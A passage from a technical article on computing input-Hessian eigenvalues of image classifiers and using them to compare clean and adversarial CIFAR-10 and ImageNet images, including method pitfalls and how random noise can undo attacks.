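| 4 | (0.892, 0.452) | (4.020, 2.248) | 4.60 |

The exact eigenvalues are 4.618 and 2.382. Each step multiplies the error by a factor that approaches (2.382/4.618)², or about 0.27. The run meets the stopping rule at the eighth product, with an estimate of 4.618.

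The 0.01% threshold follows Yao and colleagues, who ran power iteration to a relative error of 10⁻⁴. The rule in step 4 compares successive estimates because the true eigenvalue is unknown during a run. It may stop too early when the two largest eigenvalues are close. If the second is 99% of the first, each step removes only about 2% of the remaining error, and the run can stop with an estimate 0.5% too low. That error hardly matters when comparing images whose top eigenvalues differ tenfold.

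The gradient is often a better starting vector than a random one. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with the top eigenvector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the top eigenvector over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average rose to 0.90 after they trained the network further on adversarial images.

Once the software has computed g, each step of power iteration takes one pass back through the gradient calculation, so 20 steps take roughly as much computation as 20 gradients. The software can process a batch of 100 images in parallel, with a separate v and λ for each.

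### Lanczos iteration

Power iteration uses only the latest vector. Lanczos iteration also draws on the earlier ones, so it usually needs fewer products, and it returns several eigenvalues at once:

1. Start with a random vector q₀ of length 1.
2. Compute r = Hqₖ and record αₖ = qₖ · r.
3. Subtract from r its components along qₖ and qₖ₋₁.
4. Record βₖ = ‖r‖ and set qₖ₊₁ = r/βₖ. Return to step 2, or stop if βₖ is nearly zero or the products have run out.
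5. Build a small matrix T with the α values on its diagonal and the β values directly above and below it, and compute its eigenvalues with a standard routine.

The eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, and the largest and smallest are usually the most accurate. For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 3), starting from (1, 0), the method gives α₀ = 4, β₀ = 1 and α₁ = 3. T is then the original matrix, so two matrix-vector products are enough to find both eigenvalues exactly.

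The Hessian of a ReLU network's loss on CIFAR-10 has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. A random starting vector is therefore a mixture of at most nine eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and a remainder that H sends to zero, so ten products are enough to find all the nonzero eigenvalues, apart from rounding errors. In longer runs, rounding gradually makes the vectors q less perpendicular, and T then lists the same large eigenvalue several times. Subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones prevents this.

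*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) takes ten Lanczos steps in single precision, and its published pseudocode omits this correction. The omission is unlikely to matter over ten steps. But the paper applies the method to the average Hessian of a data set, which can have far more than nine nonzero eigenvalues, so ten steps can only approximate the largest one.

### The small-matrix shortcut for ReLU networks

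*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* shows how to compute the top eigenvalue for a ReLU network without iteration, using the closed form H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. Because diag(p) − ppᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, it can be written as LLᵀ. Setting B = JᵀL gives H = BBᵀ, which is 3,072 × 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The matrix C = BᵀB has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is only 10 × 10.

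BBᵀ and BᵀB have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose BBᵀu = λu with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by Bᵀ gives

BᵀB(Bᵀu) = λ(Bᵀu)

so Bᵀu is an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue. It can't be the zero vector, because BBᵀu would then be zero as well. The same argument works in the other direction.

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* obtains L by Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix. Many software routines for it reject diag(p) − ppᵀ, because one of its eigenvalues is zero. An explicit factor avoids the problem. Let ḡ be the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities:

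ḡ = Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

Choosing L = diag(√p) − p(√p)ᵀ satisfies LLᵀ = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and column j of B becomes √pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ḡ). The entries of the small matrix are then

Cᵢⱼ = √(pᵢpⱼ) (∇zᵢ − ḡ) · (∇zⱼ − ḡ)

The calculation needs one backward pass per class, to get the gradient of each logit, and the eigenvalues of a small matrix.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and two possible classes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and logit gradients (6, 0) and (0, −8). The average gradient ḡ is (5.4, −0.8), and the logit gradients differ from it by (0.6, 0.8) and (−5.4, −7.2). C has rows (0.9, −2.7) and (−2.7, 8.1), so its eigenvalues are 9 and 0. The margin gradient is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the two-class formula also gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.

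The shortcut is the best choice for CIFAR-10 because ten backward passes give every nonzero eigenvalue without a stopping rule. With 1,000 ImageNet classes it needs 1,000 backward passes, so power iteration takes less compute if only the top eigenvalue is needed. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* reports about 4.2 seconds for the full calculation on one ImageNet image, using a ResNet-50 on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti GPU.

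With smooth activations such as GELU, C gives only the softmax term of the Hessian, so comparing it with the result of exact products shows how much the curvature of the logits contributes.

### Software

*Position* (2025) introduces curvlinops, a PyTorch library that represents a curvature matrix as a linear operator, which multiplies vectors as the matrix would but doesn't store its entries. Users can pass the operator to standard eigenvalue routines. Yao and colleagues published the code for their 2018 study as HessianFlow.

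Tools that compute Hessian eigenvalues usually differentiate with respect to a network's weights. One can get an input Hessian from them by wrapping the network so that it first adds a vector δ to the image, setting δ to zero, and making δ the only trainable weight. The second derivatives with respect to δ then equal those with respect to the pixels. This should be done for one image at a time, because a δ shared by a batch gives the average of the images' Hessians.

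### Faults and how they show

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each layer's values by the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead of by stored constants. PyTorch models start in training mode, and unless it is switched off, an image's eigenvalue depends on the other images in its batch. The logits also stop being piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can show negative eigenvalues. One test for this fault is to measure an image alone and again in two different batches. The three results should agree to several digits. Every forward pass in training mode changes the stored constants, so the saved model needs to be reloaded before a faulty measurement is repeated.

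Granziol's code adds up the Hessian-vector products of all images in a batch, using one shared vector v, which gives the top eigenvalue of the average Hessian. This suits the study's aim of finding backdoors. An attacker adds a small mark to some training images and changes their labels, so the network learns to respond to the mark. The top eigenvector of the average Hessian can then reveal the mark. But the average is misleading for single images. If ten images each have one nonzero eigenvalue of 10, in ten perpendicular directions, their average Hessian has a top eigenvalue of 1. A program that averages this way returns one number for the whole batch, and the number tends to fall as the batch grows.

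PyTorch's cross-entropy loss by default averages over the batch instead of summing, which divides each image's Hessian by the batch size. In a batch of 128 images, an eigenvalue of 25 becomes about 0.2. Granziol's code corrects for this by multiplying by the batch size. Without the correction, the same image's eigenvalue halves when the batch size doubles, which is a way to detect the error.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative for a GELU network, or when H is the Hessian of a confidence or a margin. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and −5, the estimates converge to −5, and a program that reports ‖Hv‖ instead of v · Hv returns 5. A second run on H + 5I, where I is the identity matrix, gives the top eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of H + 5I are 9, 6 and 0, so the run converges to 9, and subtracting 5 gives 4. Lanczos iteration finds both the largest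 and smallest eigenvalues in one run.

In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) compute the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian of a margin. They take ten steps of gradient ascent on ‖Hv‖, rescaling v to length 1 after each step. The method is reasonable for their purpose, but its result is not comparable with a largest signed eigenvalue.

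Two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign can also make the stopping rule fail. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its estimate is 0 every time, so the run stops at once with the wrong answer. A second run from a different random vector usually reveals the error.

**Single precision at confident images.** The loss curvature of a confident image depends on 1 − p, and single precision stores numbers just below 1 in steps of 0.00000006. At a margin of 14, 1 − p is about 0.0000008, so rounding p can change it by several per cent. Above a margin of about 17.3, the stored confidence is exactly 1. Exact Hessian-vector products then lose part of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the eigenvalue can be badly wrong or negative. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features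 in Deep Learning Interpretation* mentions a related problem. Its optimisation method has a setting that must be larger than half the top eigenvalue, and the paper adds 10 to this setting because numerical error in the eigenvalue could make the method fail.

Repeating the computation in double precision for a few confidently classified images shows whether rounding matters. The formula for C above is much less sensitive to rounding, because the largest contributions come from the unlikely classes, whose small probabilities single precision stores accurately.

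### Checks with known answers

On CIFAR-10, the full Hessian is small enough to compute for one or two images as a check. Each of its 3,072 columns is the product of the Hessian with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The resulting matrix should be symmetric, and its largest eigenvalue, computed with a standard eigenvalue routine, should match the result of power iteration.

For a ReLU network, a single gradient gives a lower limit for every image. Let g be the gradient of the loss for label y, computed for the image alone. Then

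λ ≥ p_y‖g‖² / (1 − p_y)

To derive this, let vₖ be the first-order change in logit k for a step of length 1 along g. The second derivative of the loss along g is the variance of these changes, weighted by the class probabilities. Let v̄ be the weighted average change over all classes except y. The variance is at least p_y(1 − p_y)(v̄ − v_y)², the part that comes from the difference between class y and the rest. The loss rises at the rate ‖g‖ = (1 − p_y)(v̄ − v_y), and substituting for v̄ − v_y gives the limit.

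With two classes, the top eigenvalue equals the lower limit. At a confidence of 0.9 and a gradient of length 1, both are 0.9/0.1 = 9, as in the example above. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* proves that the two are also nearly equal when there are many classes, the confidence is close to 1, and the other classes share the remaining probability equally. In other cases the eigenvalue can be well above the limit. If a program returns a value clearly below the limit for a ReLU network, the program has a bug, and the scale of the loss is a good first thing to check.

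## Comparing eigenvalues on clean and adversarial images

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared clean and adversarial images using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian for 1,024 images and plotted the values as a histogram. On average, the eigenvalues were an order of magnitude higher for the adversarial images. The paper doesn't give numerical means or medians, so the difference can't be stated more precisely.

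The first version of the paper, from February 2020, claimed only a first-order effect, a difference in gradients. The histogram and the curvature claim are in the June 2020 version, so citations of the eigenvalue result should use that version.

Dziedzic and Krishnan do not say in the text or the caption which attack they used, which function they differentiated, or how confident the network was on either group of images. They most likely differentiated the loss, and they probably used Carlini and Wagner's attack with attack confidence zero, as they did in a related experiment on gradients. Elsewhere in the paper they used PGD with an initial limit of 0.3 per pixel value, almost ten times the common 8/255. An attack that strong would probably have moved most images far past the decision boundary, where the eigenvalue is small.

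### The gradient anomaly

Dziedzic and Krishnan describe their evidence on gradients in more detail. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept the 93.9% that the network classified correctly, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on each with attack confidence set to zero. For every image they compared ten gradients, each computed with a different class as the label. The shortest gradient belonged to the original class for 99% of the clean images. It belonged to the adversarial class, the one the network now predicted, for only 1% of the adversarial images. They call this mismatch a "gradient anomaly".

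The anomaly can't happen with two classes, because the loss gradient for label k then has length (1 − pₖ)‖∇m‖, so the more probable class always has the shorter gradient. With more classes, the loss gradient for label k is ḡ − ∇zₖ, where ḡ is the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities. The class whose logit gradient is closest to ḡ has the shortest loss gradient, and that class can have almost no probability.

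For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the logit gradients are (5, 0) for the original class, (−5, 0) for the adversarial class and (0, 3) for a third class with negligible probability. The gradient of the margin between the original and adversarial classes has length 10. The table lists the length of the loss gradient for each label.

| Image | Original class's margin over the adversarial class | Original label | Adversarial label | Third label |
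|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| Just past the boundary | −0.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Far past the boundary | −4.6 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 5.7 |

Just past the boundary, the average ḡ lies almost midway between the gradients of the two leading logits, and the third class's gradient is closer to ḡ than either of those gradients is. The anomaly ends when the adversarial class's probability exceeds 0.66. Dziedzic and Krishnan's other observations fit this account. With untargeted attacks, the gradients for the original and adversarial classes were longer than those for other classes, and the anomaly was more likely when the attack had changed the image less. A clean image near the decision boundary could show the same anomaly.

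### Closeness to the decision boundary

Closeness to the decision boundary can also explain the larger eigenvalues. For a two-class ReLU network, the top eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², where p is the predicted probability of one class and m is the margin between the two logits. If the margin gradient keeps a length of 10 while an attack moves an image across the boundary, the eigenvalue peaks at 25, where p = 0.5.

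| Margin of the true class | Confidence in the predicted class | Top eigenvalue | Ratio to the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (clean image) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 0.52 | 25 | 25 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9 |
| −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | about 1/200 |

The eigenvalue rises until the image reaches the decision boundary, then falls as the attack pushes the image further past it. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the confidence setting controls how far past the boundary the image ends up. For one image on one network, a setting near 0 makes the adversarial eigenvalue about 25 times the clean one, a setting of 4.6 makes them equal, and a setting of 10 makes the adversarial eigenvalue 200 times smaller. The attack succeeds at all three settings. The claim that adversarial images have larger eigenvalues therefore holds only for attacks that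 stop near the boundary.

Confidences of 0.974 at the clean images and 0.5 at the adversarial ones are enough to produce a tenfold ratio between their eigenvalues, even if the network is equally sensitive at both. If the confidence at the clean images is 0.99, the difference in confidence alone predicts a ratio of 25. A measured ratio of 10 would then mean that the margin gradient at the adversarial images is about 63% as long as at the clean ones. Without the confidences, one can't tell whether the margin is steeper at the clean or the adversarial images in the 2020 histogram.

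Eigenvalues can differ among clean images at least as much as they do between clean and adversarial images, as they do between the training and test images in Yao and colleagues' network. A large eigenvalue is therefore not by itself evidence that someone has altered an image.

### Curvature along an attack

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, followed a PGD attack step by step and measured a related quantity. They trained four convolutional architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The attack took ten steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. At each step they computed the relative sharpness, which is

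‖w‖² · Tr(H_w)

Here w stands for the weights that turn the network's last features into logits, and Tr(H_w) is the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to those weights.

On CIFAR-10, relative sharpness rose until the label flipped. From about the third attack step it fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising and then levelled off. All four architectures showed this pattern. Walter and colleagues call the region beyond the peak the "uncanny valley" because the loss surface there is very flat even though the label is wrong. On CIFAR-100, the clean images were already in a fairly sharp region, which they link to the lower test accuracy. The attack again ended in a flat region. The clean-to-adversarial ratio can therefore depend on how hard the data set is.

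Relative sharpness describes the weights of a single layer, so it isn't a measurement of the input Hessian. Its closed form does contain the same dependence on confidence:

Tr(H_w) = ‖φ‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the vector of features that enters the last layer. With two classes the sum is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.02 at a confidence of 0.99. The ratio is 25, as for the input eigenvalue in the two-class example. The factor ‖φ‖² can change during an attack, but it would have to grow enormously to offset the fall in p(1 − p) at a very high confidence.

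In a later paper, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, connected the last layer to the earlier ones. They consider networks made of linear, convolutional and batch-normalisation layers with ReLU activations. If H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the inputs of one layer's ReLU units, the Hessian for the layer before it is

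WᵀDHDW

where W contains the weights between the two layers and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Carrying this calculation back to the pixels gives the closed form for the input Hessian, Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. If the Hessian with respect to the logits is zero, so is the input Hessian. A confidently misclassified image in such a network should therefore also have a small top eigenvalue, unless the logit gradients are very long there.

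Walter and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that any Hessian-based sharpness measure is largest at the last layer. This doesn't follow from the formula, because a layer that multiplies its input by 10 makes the curvature with respect to that input 100 times the curvature with respect to its output. So relative sharpness gives no estimate of how high the input eigenvalue rises at the boundary. The eigenvalue could also peak somewhat before or after the boundary, because the margin gradient changes along the path.

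The factor ‖w‖² causes another difficulty. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every row of w shifts all the logits equally for any given input, so it leaves every prediction unchanged but can make ‖w‖² arbitrarily large. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different values of relative sharpness. This undermines comparisons of the peak's height between networks, but not the rise and fall during an attack, because the weights are fixed and ‖w‖² is the same at every step.

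#### Low curvature with a steep slope

In a region that is flat in this sense, the loss is nearly linear but can still be steep. At a margin of −4.6 in the two-class example, the loss for the true label has a gradient of length 9.9 and a top eigenvalue of 0.99. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient changes the loss by about 0.99 through the gradient term and by 0.005 through the Hessian term. Walter and colleagues describe the valleys as places where gradients nearly vanish. This is true for the loss of the predicted, wrong label, whose gradient has length 0.1, but not for the loss of the true label, which an untargeted attack increases.

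Opazo measured how much a curvature-only description misses at ordinary images, using 2,048 test images and five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Opazo moved each image's last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by 0.1% of the features' length. For every network and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term that Walter and colleagues use to bound it. The gradient term, which their bound omits, was typically 10.6 times as large as that curvature term. A comparison of clean and adversarial images should therefore include gradients too.

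#### Scale of the logits

Walter and colleagues also multiplied the last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. With a large factor, the loss stayed almost constant for most of an attack and then rose suddenly. They call the stretch before the rise a basin. Images with lower relative sharpness at the start of the attack had wider basins. One would expect this if sharpness at a clean image mainly reflects the image's distance from the decision boundary.

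The same rescaling, which multiplies the logits by a constant, greatly changes the clean-to-adversarial ratio of input eigenvalues. The table shows this for the earlier clean image, which has a margin of 4.6 and a margin gradient of length 10.

| Factor on the logits | Eigenvalue at the clean image | Eigenvalue on the boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 25 | 25 |
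| 2 | 0.04 | 100 | about 2,500 |

The boundary is in the same place in all three rows, so one network may have a larger ratio than another only because it is more confident about clean images.

#### Adversarially trained networks

In the 2024 experiments, adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data, moved the flat region further from the clean images. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 networks against PGD with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, then attacked them with 20 steps and a limit of 12/255. For training limits below 4/255, sharpness rose and fell much as in an ordinary network, but the fall began later in the attack. It began later still at 4/255 and 5/255, and above 5/255 the images stayed in a sharp region until the attack ended. With 50 steps and a limit of 24/255, the attack reached flat regions in these networks too.

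The same 20-step attack could move an image well past an ordinary network's decision boundary, where curvature is low, but leave it near a robust network's boundary, where curvature peaks. The robust network would then have higher curvature at adversarial images because the attack was less effective against it. Comparing the networks at equal depth past the boundary avoids this problem.

### Other attacks and newer networks

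Some attackers look for flat regions of the loss so that an image made with one network will fool others too. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduces one such attack, PGN, and maps the loss around images made with PGN and other attacks on an Inception-v3 network. The loss looks flatter around the PGN images, although the maps cover only two randomly chosen images. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) adds a sharpness penalty to the attack's objective and, in its preferred version, applies it only after some iterations. Either attack might give a much smaller clean-to-adversarial ratio than Dziedzic and Krishnan found.

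Curvature also varies among attacks that stay close to the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies attackers who see only the predicted label and must query the network repeatedly to find a smaller change. It estimates curvature by the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian of the loss, at the intermediate adversarial images for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average eigenvalue was higher for its own attack, DPAttack, than for competing attacks, and DPAttack also shrank the change faster, especially early on. The comparison is between attacks, so it doesn't test the tenfold ratio between adversarial and clean images.

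The paper uses the eigenvalue to estimate how sharply the decision boundary bends, but the two can be unrelated. When the margin is linear, the boundary is flat, but the loss still has an eigenvalue of 25 when the margin gradient has length 10. For images on the boundary between two classes that share nearly all the probability, a higher eigenvalue in a ReLU network means a steeper margin. Measuring the bend requires the second derivatives of the margin along the boundary, divided by the length of the margin gradient.

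No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 comparison on a current network, such as a vision transformer, though a paper on another subject could include one. Results from ReLU networks may not apply to transformers. Walter and colleagues note that their argument about curvature passing back from the last layer does not hold for transformers, because attention can add its own curvature.

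The choice of label could also produce a large ratio in a transformer. In the earlier example of a margin with curvature of its own, the top eigenvalue was 0.99 with the predicted label and 19.8 with the other label. If a correctly classified clean image and a misclassified adversarial image both had these eigenvalues, the ratio would be 20 with the true label and 1 with the predicted label, even though the network is equally curved at both images. Studies of GELU networks or transformers should report the ratio with each label.

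### Designing a fair comparison

A sound comparison starts from clean images that the network classifies correctly and pairs each with its adversarial version. The experimenter should state how many attacks failed and what was done with those images. Dropping them removes the images hardest to attack, which may also have the smallest eigenvalues, so the clean and adversarial averages should cover the same images.

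The comparison then needs several other groups of images. The table lists the eigenvalues expected in a two-class ReLU network if they depend only on confidence, assuming the margin gradient has length 10 everywhere.

| Group | Example confidence in the predicted class | Expected top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified clean images | 0.99 | 1 |
| The same images plus random noise as long as the attack's change | 0.99 | about 1 |
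| Clean images near the boundary | 0.52 | 25 |
| Misclassified clean images | 0.90 | 9 |
| Adversarial images, attack confidence near 0 | 0.52 | 25 |
| Adversarial images, attack confidence 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |

The most informative control is a set of clean images with the same confidence as the adversarial images. If the adversarial images still have larger eigenvalues, either the margin must be steeper at the adversarial images or the network must have other curvature. There may be few clean images with a confidence near 0.5, but the experimenter can instead set the attack confidence to each clean image's own margin. A clean image with a margin of 4.6 is then paired with an adversarial image that has a margin of 4.6 for the wrong class. This gives a matched pair for almost every image that the attack can push that far.

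With ten classes, matching two images on confidence alone doesn't make their eigenvalues comparable. Suppose the ten logit gradients are perpendicular to one another and every margin gradient has length 10. The top eigenvalue is 25 if two classes each have probability 0.5, but about 14 if one class has probability 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally. Matching images on the probabilities of their two most likely classes removes most of this difference.

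Comparing adversarial images with misclassified clean images separates the effect of an attack from that of a wrong label. Dziedzic and Krishnan's ResNet-18 classified 93.56% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly and misclassified the other 644 images. If the eigenvalues of these images match those of adversarial images with similar probabilities, the attack affects the eigenvalues only through the probabilities it produces.

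Adding random noise as large as the attack shows whether any change of that size raises the eigenvalue. In the two-class example, the shortest successful attack has length 0.46. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise of about that length has a standard deviation of 0.0083 per pixel value. It typically changes the margin by 0.08, so the eigenvalue should stay within about 10% of the clean one. A much larger change in the eigenvalue would suggest that the logits bend, or change slope at kinks, very close to the clean image.

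Several attack strengths are necessary because one strength gives only one point on a curve. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, confidences of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 would cover the rise and fall in the example, but the useful range depends on the scale of the network's logits. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried attack confidences of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 when they studied gradients and softmax confidence, and the strongest attacks already reached almost 100% softmax confidence at an attack confidence of about 10. Their eigenvalue histogram does not include a series of attack strengths. For PGD, the experimenter can record the eigenvalue and the margin after every step, as Walter and colleagues did with relative sharpness, and plot one against the other.

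An attack with confidence zero leaves the image so close to the boundary that rounding its pixel values when saving it can undo the attack. Rounding to 256 levels typically changes each pixel value by 0.0011. If the margin gradient has length 10, this shifts the margin by about 0.011, so an image with a margin of −0.005 may return to its original label. The experimenter should check the label after rounding and compute the eigenvalue on the saved image.

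Comparing means can hide most of the difference between clean and adversarial images. Suppose 90% of the clean images have a margin of 7 and an eigenvalue of 0.09, the other 10% lie on the decision boundary with an eigenvalue of 25, and all the adversarial images have an eigenvalue of 25. The mean for the clean images is 2.6, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% on the boundary. The ratio of means is therefore about 10, while the ratio of medians is about 275. Readers could see the typical difference from the medians and quartiles of both groups, a histogram on a logarithmic scale, and the median of the paired ratios.

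Each eigenvalue should be reported with the length of the gradient of the margin between the two leading classes, which takes one extra backward pass to compute. If this length is the same for clean and adversarial images in a two-class ReLU network, confidence accounts for the whole difference in curvature. If it is larger for adversarial images, the network is more sensitive there, and the increase can be compared across attack strengths without being distorted by the eigenvalue's peak at the decision boundary.

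## Predicting the effect of random noise from curvature

To explain why random noise often undoes an attack, Dziedzic and Krishnan add the worst-case limits on the gradient and Hessian terms into one bound on f, the confidence of a single class. For a perturbation of length r,

change in f ≤ r‖g‖ + ½r²λ

where g is the gradient and λ the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

### A bound for the worst direction

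A perturbation reaches the limit on the gradient term only if it points along g, and the limit on the Hessian term only if it points along the top eigenvector. Random noise has no preferred direction, so in thousands of dimensions it stays far below both limits.

The bound also leaves out the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which can be large at the length of typical noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per pixel value, on the 0-to-1 scale, has a length of about 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66 on CIFAR-10. Take the two-class example with a margin gradient of length 10 and a confidence of 0.99, and let f be the loss. The bound limits the rise in loss to 1.5, but a step of length 1.66 straight towards the other class raises it by 12, because the step crosses the decision boundary, where the loss steepens. At an image on the boundary, the bound is instead too high, at 43 when the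 true maximum is 16. If f is a confidence, any limit above 1 is useless, since a confidence can't change by more than 1.

### The mean and spread under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation s. It has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes, so the eigenvectors of H can serve as the axes. Let εᵢ be the component of the noise ε along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. To second order,

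change in f ≈ gᵀε + ½ Σᵢ λᵢεᵢ²

The gradient term averages zero, and each εᵢ² averages s². The mean change is therefore

(s²/2) · Tr(H)

where the trace Tr(H) is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The variance of gᵀε is s²‖g‖². The variance of εᵢ² is 2s⁴, so the Hessian term adds s⁴λᵢ²/2 for each eigenvalue. The two terms are uncorrelated, because their product contains an odd number of noise factors and averages zero. The variance of the change is

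s²‖g‖² + (s⁴/2)‖H‖²_F

where ‖H‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

Suppose d = 3,072, s = 0.03, and H has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 25. The mean change is 0.00045 × 25, or 0.011. A perturbation of the same length along the top eigenvector would have a Hessian term of 34.6, which is d times as large because a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along any one eigenvector.

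In the two-class example, an image on the decision boundary has an eigenvalue of 25 and a loss gradient of length 5. Under noise, the gradient term raises or lowers the loss at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The Hessian term raises it by 0.011 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The next table gives the same quantities for images classified more confidently, with the predicted class as the label.

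| Confidence | Top eigenvalue | Mean change in loss | Spread from the gradient | Spread from the Hessian | Hessian term in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 34.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0041 | 0.03 | 0.0057 | 12.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00045 | 0.003 | 0.00063 | 1.4 |

In a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, the loss Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and at most nine positive ones, so its trace lies between the top eigenvalue λ and 9λ. With smooth activations, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, and these bounds can fail. For example, if the only nonzero eigenvalues are 25 and −25, the trace is zero and random noise has no second-order effect on the loss on average.

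Even with an exact trace of the loss Hessian, one can't predict which label the noise will favour. In a ReLU network this Hessian is the same for every label, so a little noise raises the average loss of the original label and of the adversarial label by the same amount. A tenfold increase in the eigenvalue, from 2.5 to 25, raises that shared amount from 0.001 to 0.011. Predicting how the noise affects the label requires looking at the margin.

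### How often noise changes a label

If the margin m is linear near the image, Gaussian noise changes it by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s‖∇m‖. The distance to the boundary is D = m/‖∇m‖, and the noise carries the image across with probability

Φ(−D/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. The confident image in the two-class example lies 0.46 from the boundary, so noise with s = 0.03 practically never changes its label, although the noise is 3.6 times as long as that distance.

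Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply this relation in reverse, using the error rate to infer the distance to the nearest error. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at s = 0.1, its nearest error must be about 0.23 from the image. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies lie about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

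Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes with the shortest distance that changes the label. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with the shortest route to the boundary, so for a linear classifier the distance in a random direction is of the order of √d times the shortest distance. The factor √d is 55 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for the ImageNet networks they tested.

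They also study perturbations that are only partly random. An attacker gets a random subspace of m dimensions and picks the smallest perturbation inside it that changes the prediction. The required length falls to about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, so with 1% of the dimensions it is ten times the shortest distance, which may still be invisible. For four networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured length, averaged over 1,000 images, was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one for subspaces from the full space down to d/100 dimensions. These measurements don't cover pure noise (m = 1), where the theorem's constants allow a wide range of lengths.

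### Experiments that restore the label

Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked images from the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set with PGD (40 steps from a random start) and with the Carlini–Wagner attack (100 steps). They looked for small changes that would produce any wrong label, and did not adapt the attacks to a defence. Accuracy fell to 0%. They then perturbed each attacked image again before classifying it, using either random noise (Gaussian or uniform) or compression, such as rounding the colours or discarding high frequencies.

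At the best strength, accuracy returned to about 85% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 70% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. The length of the perturbation mattered far more than its type, and the accuracy curves for noise and compression peaked at about the same length. This may be because compression doesn't depend on the network's gradients, so it affects the margin much as a random direction would, but the experiment doesn't test this.

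Noise also lowers accuracy on clean images. With Gaussian noise of s = 0.03, the ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.53% of 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With uniform noise, accuracy on the full test set was 92.59% at a strength of 0.03, 85.2% at 0.07 and 70.67% at 0.1. The best noise is therefore strong enough to undo the attack without making the image much harder to classify.

#### The recovery window

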